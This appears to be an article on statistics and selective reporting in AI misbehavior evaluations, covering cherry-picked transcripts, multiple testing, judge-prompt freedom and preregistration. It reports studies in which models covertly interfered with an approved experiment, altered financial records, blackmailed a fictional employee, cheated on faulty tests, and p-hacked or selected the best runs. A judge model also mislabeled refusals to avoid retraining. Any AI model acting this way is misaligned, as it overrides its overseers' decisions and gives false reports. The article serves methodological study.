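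Readers can seldom detect selection from the results alone. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) looked for signs of it in automated explanations such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been higher". Changing the seed often affected quality scores more than cherry-picking did, so the cherry-picked explanations didn't stand out. Publishing the seeds doesn't solve this if the researcher left out other seeds they ran.

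### Fifty scenarios with the same rate

Suppose the team runs an agent 20 times in each of 50 scenarios. Unknown to the team, the scenarios make no difference, and the agent turns philosophical in 10% of runs in all of them. The chance that a particular scenario shows the behavior in at least 5 of its 20 runs is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.043$$

About two of the 50 scenarios will therefore show a rate of 25% or more by chance. There is a 43% chance that at least one will show 30% or more.

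Suppose a team tests 50 scenarios and reports only the one with the most philosophical runs, 5 out of 20. The Wilson interval is 11% to 47%. If the scenario's true rate is 10%, the interval misses it even though the arithmetic is correct. The interval accounts for chance in a scenario chosen beforehand, but not for picking the highest of 50. In 100 fresh runs of the same scenario, the team would expect about 10 philosophical runs and would almost never see 25. The new estimate should exclude the original 20 runs, because including them would raise it to about 12.5%.

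In a real search, some scenarios probably do matter. Suppose the true rate is 10% in 45 scenarios and 30% in the other five.

| True rate | Scenarios | Expected number showing 5 or more of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 5 | 3.8 |

About six scenarios will stand out, two of them by luck, and the team can't tell which two from the first 20 runs. It is better to give each of these candidates 100 fresh runs than to set a stricter threshold at the start. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 50 scenarios below 5% would require a result that occurs by chance less than 0.1% of the time, which here means 8 of 20 runs. A scenario with a true rate of 30% reaches 8 of 20 only 23% of the time, so the team would miss most of the scenarios it was looking for.

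Fresh runs correct for a rate that was high by chance, but not for how the scenario was chosen. If the team rewrites a scenario until the behavior becomes common, the rate will stay high in new runs because the scenario brings out the behavior. It is still uncertain how often agents encounter similar scenarios.

### Freedom in labeling and analysis

Pilditch and colleagues point out that when a language model reads the transcripts, the analyst chooses the judge model, its instructions, the unit of analysis and the statistics. With three judges, four definitions, two units and two rules for excluding runs, an analyst could analyze the same transcripts in 48 different ways.

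In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change social science results. They repeated 37 labeling tasks from published studies, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of the hypotheses where the reference labels did show an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction.

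These figures show what someone could do on purpose, but a researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random would still have reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models tested. The risk was highest for results near the usual significance threshold, where error rates approached 70%. Current judges are probably more accurate, and agent transcripts differ from texts such as political manifestos. But even the accurate models in the study sometimes led to wrong conclusions, because a few errors concentrated in one group can make the groups appear to differ.

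Selective reporting also occurs when an agent does the analysis. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave coding agents simulated data in which every effect was zero. A single preplanned test would give a significant result 5% of the time, but a Claude Sonnet model reported one 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study by Owen in which research agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection.

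### A search that the researchers disclosed

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) state in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they were looking for bad behavior. They wrote scenarios set in fictional workplaces, tested them on models with the auditing tool Petri, and refined them after reading the transcripts. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model and used a GPT-5.5 judge to sort the runs by outcome. They reported Wilson intervals and released the transcripts. The agents had assigned work, so the rates don't apply to agents without a task.

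In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and has already objected to an experiment, but its managers have decided to go ahead. Some models interfered with the experiment without authorization. The judge labeled the interference covert if the model presented the altered work as legitimate, and disclosed if the model told the team about it.

| Model | Covert | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
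| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Ten other models together | 0 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs (interval 76% to 99%) and did so covertly in 11 (interval 34% to 74%). Luck is not a plausible explanation for the covert result, because if the true rate were 10%, 11 or more covert runs in 20 would occur less than once in a million tries. But the researchers had refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the result shows what Gemini does in a situation they developed partly by watching Gemini. They warn against using it to rank models.

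Each of the ten other models showed no covert interference in 20 runs, but a model with a covert rate of about 16% could still produce that result. The 200 runs together limit the average rate across the ten models to about 2%, which still allows one model at 16% and nine at zero. A different version of the scenario might also have brought out covert interference in one of these models.

Refining a scenario against a model doesn't guarantee a high rate for that model. Opus 4.5, for example, never interfered covertly in a scenario refined against it. In another scenario, a company founder wants to hide a payment from investors. Much of the refinement was against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in 20 of 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, compared with 2 for Opus 4.5. Tailoring the scenario to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 can't easily explain the high rates for DeepSeek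 V4 and Grok 4.3.

Lynch and colleagues also say that they open each case study with the clearest example they found, and that for the main ones they used runs in which the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Gemini wrote this in 12 of its 20 runs of the experiment scenario. Choosing one of the other eight is reasonable, because a model's behavior is harder to interpret when it suspects a test, but someone who read only that transcript would not know how often Gemini was suspicious. The rate of covert behavior was similar in the runs where Gemini voiced suspicion (7 of 12) and those where it didn't (4 of 8), though these numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

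In another scenario, the striking transcript and the reported rate measure different things. Opus 4.5 believes that its company is about to publish a misleading safety claim, and it helps a hesitant employee raise the matter in a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI companies. The researchers quote both its assurance to her that "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower" and its offer to "give you everything I have" if she acts. Quoting only the first would make the model look restrained, and quoting only the second would make it look determined.

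The researchers' chart for this scenario counts only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Opus 4.5 did so in 0 of 20 runs. The chart doesn't count coaching the employee, and the researchers had no reliable judge for it, so nobody knows how common it is. Opus 4.5 disclosed information more often in earlier versions of the scenario, where the employee was more active, so a report based on one of those versions would have given a higher rate.

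The judge's instructions can matter just as much. In a separate test, Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction, and asked whether it had complied. When the prompt included a warning that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "compliant" in 85.6% of calls. Reversing the stated consequence cut this to 16.7%. Keeping the original warning but defining "compliant" more strictly cut it to 6.7%, although the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls. A researcher who tried several judge prompts could therefore report very different rates depending on which prompt they chose. The transcripts were about surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, subjects on which Claude models often object, so the test does not fairly compare them with other companies'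 models.

Lynch and colleagues don't say how many scenarios they tried and abandoned, so readers can't tell whether the reported failures turn up in every second scenario or only after a long search.

### What a single case can support

Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. One of their examples is a story from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4. The model supposedly tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

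They also criticize a study of models cheating at chess because it counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they could simply have been bad moves. They make the same point with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Only a pattern over many calls can show whether the player is cheating or making mistakes.

The best reply is that a single case can settle some claims. If a company says its model never deceives the people it works for, one genuine counterexample proves the company wrong, even if the situation was contrived. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected several such responses. Lynch, who led Anthropic's 2025 study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, said the researchers had closed off the model's other options one by one. If it planned to email the chief executive, they added to the scenario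 that the chief executive was on a plane. The model could still have accepted being replaced, so the study shows that blackmail is possible. But because the researchers kept changing the scenario to remove alternatives, the result is a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

As Transformer notes, most news reports failed to stress that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, replied that they had stated this prominently and shouldn't necessarily be blamed for misreadings.

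Another argument for relying on single cases is that waiting for better evidence could be dangerous if the risk is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that researchers should assess evidence the same way whatever is at stake, and that weak claims damage the credibility of the whole field. They also accept that early, less careful reports are sometimes justified. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because high stakes can justify acting on weak evidence without making it stronger. For example, a company could sensibly delay a product because of a 5% chance of serious harm without claiming that harm is likely.

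The practical recommendations are less controversial. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne finds it hard to argue against control conditions, careful definitions and restrained conclusions, and suspects that people mostly disagree about how many studies lack them. Other researchers told Transformer that the criticism applies to only some of the work. Summerfield and colleagues also say this, and praise one Anthropic study for its control condition.

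### Showing what the reader would not otherwise see

Dubois and colleagues advise using examples to communicate a finding but not to reach one. A report can follow this advice by printing randomly drawn transcripts beside the chosen example. The team numbers all its runs, draws five with a published seed, and prints them whatever they contain. If the behavior occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it, so readers get a fair impression of how ordinary most runs are.

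The team should also report everything it tried. For the search described earlier, two sentences would be enough: "We ran 50 scenarios 20 times each, then used 100 fresh runs to retest the six that had produced at least five cases. Four stayed above 20%." The report should list abandoned prompts, judges and definitions in the same way.

Released logs let other people check the labels or apply a different definition. Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts, the record of which runs the analyst selected, the judge's settings, the analysis code, the stored results and the software versions. But released logs don't show unreleased runs, so they don't replace the count. A team that has to withhold some transcripts for privacy or security can at least report how many it withheld and why.

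### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration means writing down a study's plan, with a date others can check, before collecting the data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan cover the prompts, model version, temperature, analysis and limits of the intended claims. The plan should also list which comparisons count toward the error rate. Researchers can still explore the data, as long as they label anything they add as exploratory.

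For the hypothetical study of philosophical agents, the plan would name the model and folder and set the sample at 100 runs with a task and 100 without. It would include the codebook, the judge's full prompt, and the rule for handling failed runs. It would also define what difference between the two groups would count against the claim.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration is a weaker safeguard when the analysis uses an existing language model. A medical researcher can't analyze patients who haven't joined the trial yet, but a researcher using an existing model can privately try many prompts and then register the one that gives the desired answer. They propose naming in advance which future models would qualify and running the registered analysis on the first one released.

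One study tested whether configurations of prompts and settings that gave a misleading answer with one model would also do so with the next. It used 20 models, 11 configurations and two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 AI had written, presumably none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which was about half the time. The misleading answer did not recur with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second. In the study's preregistered test, 6 of 7 misleading configurations did not mislead with the new model.

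Some of those failures may have occurred because the original results were due to chance. On the diary question, a configuration counted as misleading if the model chose the second day for at least 53% of the diaries. A model guessing at random on 100 diaries would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, and would often fall short when tested again. Thomas and colleagues also report results for other thresholds.

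In studies of agents, this method is better suited to choosing the judge than the agent, because a claim about one agent can't be confirmed by testing its successor. A team could register its codebook, check the next suitable judge model against human labels, and then have that model label the runs. To test the agent, the team could register the plan and then write new folders.

### Seventeen preregistered experiments

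Vaid (2026) used preregistration on a large scale in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a study of whether agents would cheat more after seeing a teammate cheat. The agents worked on assigned programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions prohibited cheating by writing code aimed at the test.

Vaid wrote a protocol before each of 17 experiments, fixing the design, the number of agents, the main outcome, the comparisons and the analysis code. Each protocol also included a predicted range for each result, which makes a wrong prediction easy to spot. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. Any change during an experiment had to be recorded with a date and a reason.

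A fixed rule flagged submissions for possible cheating. Language models that weren't told which condition each submission came from then checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. These models could share errors that people would have caught. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flags were right. Vaid revised the rule, and in the next six experiments at least 99% were right.

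Vaid also used Holm's method to correct for the number of comparisons in each experiment. The method ranks comparisons by p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. With $m$ comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$ to count as significant, the next smallest below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails.

In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That gap is too large to come from choosing a favorable analysis, but the result does depend on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, all of them reported the faulty test instead of cheating.

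Preregistration didn't prevent selective reporting in the abstract. According to the abstract, cheating carries over to new tasks. On a second problem, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted cheat and 32% among those shown an empty record. The paper also reports two weaker results that the abstract omits. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. These experiments used different conditions, and the networks never labeled a cheat as accepted, so the results don't contradict each other. But quoting only the abstract would make the effect sound more general than it is.

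Vaid reaches the total of 20,111 agents by counting an agent once for every round it takes part in. Counting each agent only once in the two experiments with the most rounds gives about 12,400. Vaid intends to release the protocols, results and code when the article is published. Until then, outsiders can't check the plans against the results.

### A checklist for judging a report

1. Does the report claim that a behavior is possible, that it is common, that one model shows it more than another, or that something causes it?
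2. How many scenarios, prompts and models did the researchers try, including those they dropped?
3. Did the reported rate come from fresh runs after they had settled on the scenario?
4. Against which models did they refine it?
5. How did they choose the printed transcript, and can readers see some drawn at random?
6. Does the rate measure the same behavior that the transcript shows?
7. Did people check the judge on new transcripts, and how many definitions and judge prompts did the researchers try?
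8. Did they fix the main analysis before seeing the results, and can anyone verify the date?
9. Can outsiders read all the runs behind the rate?
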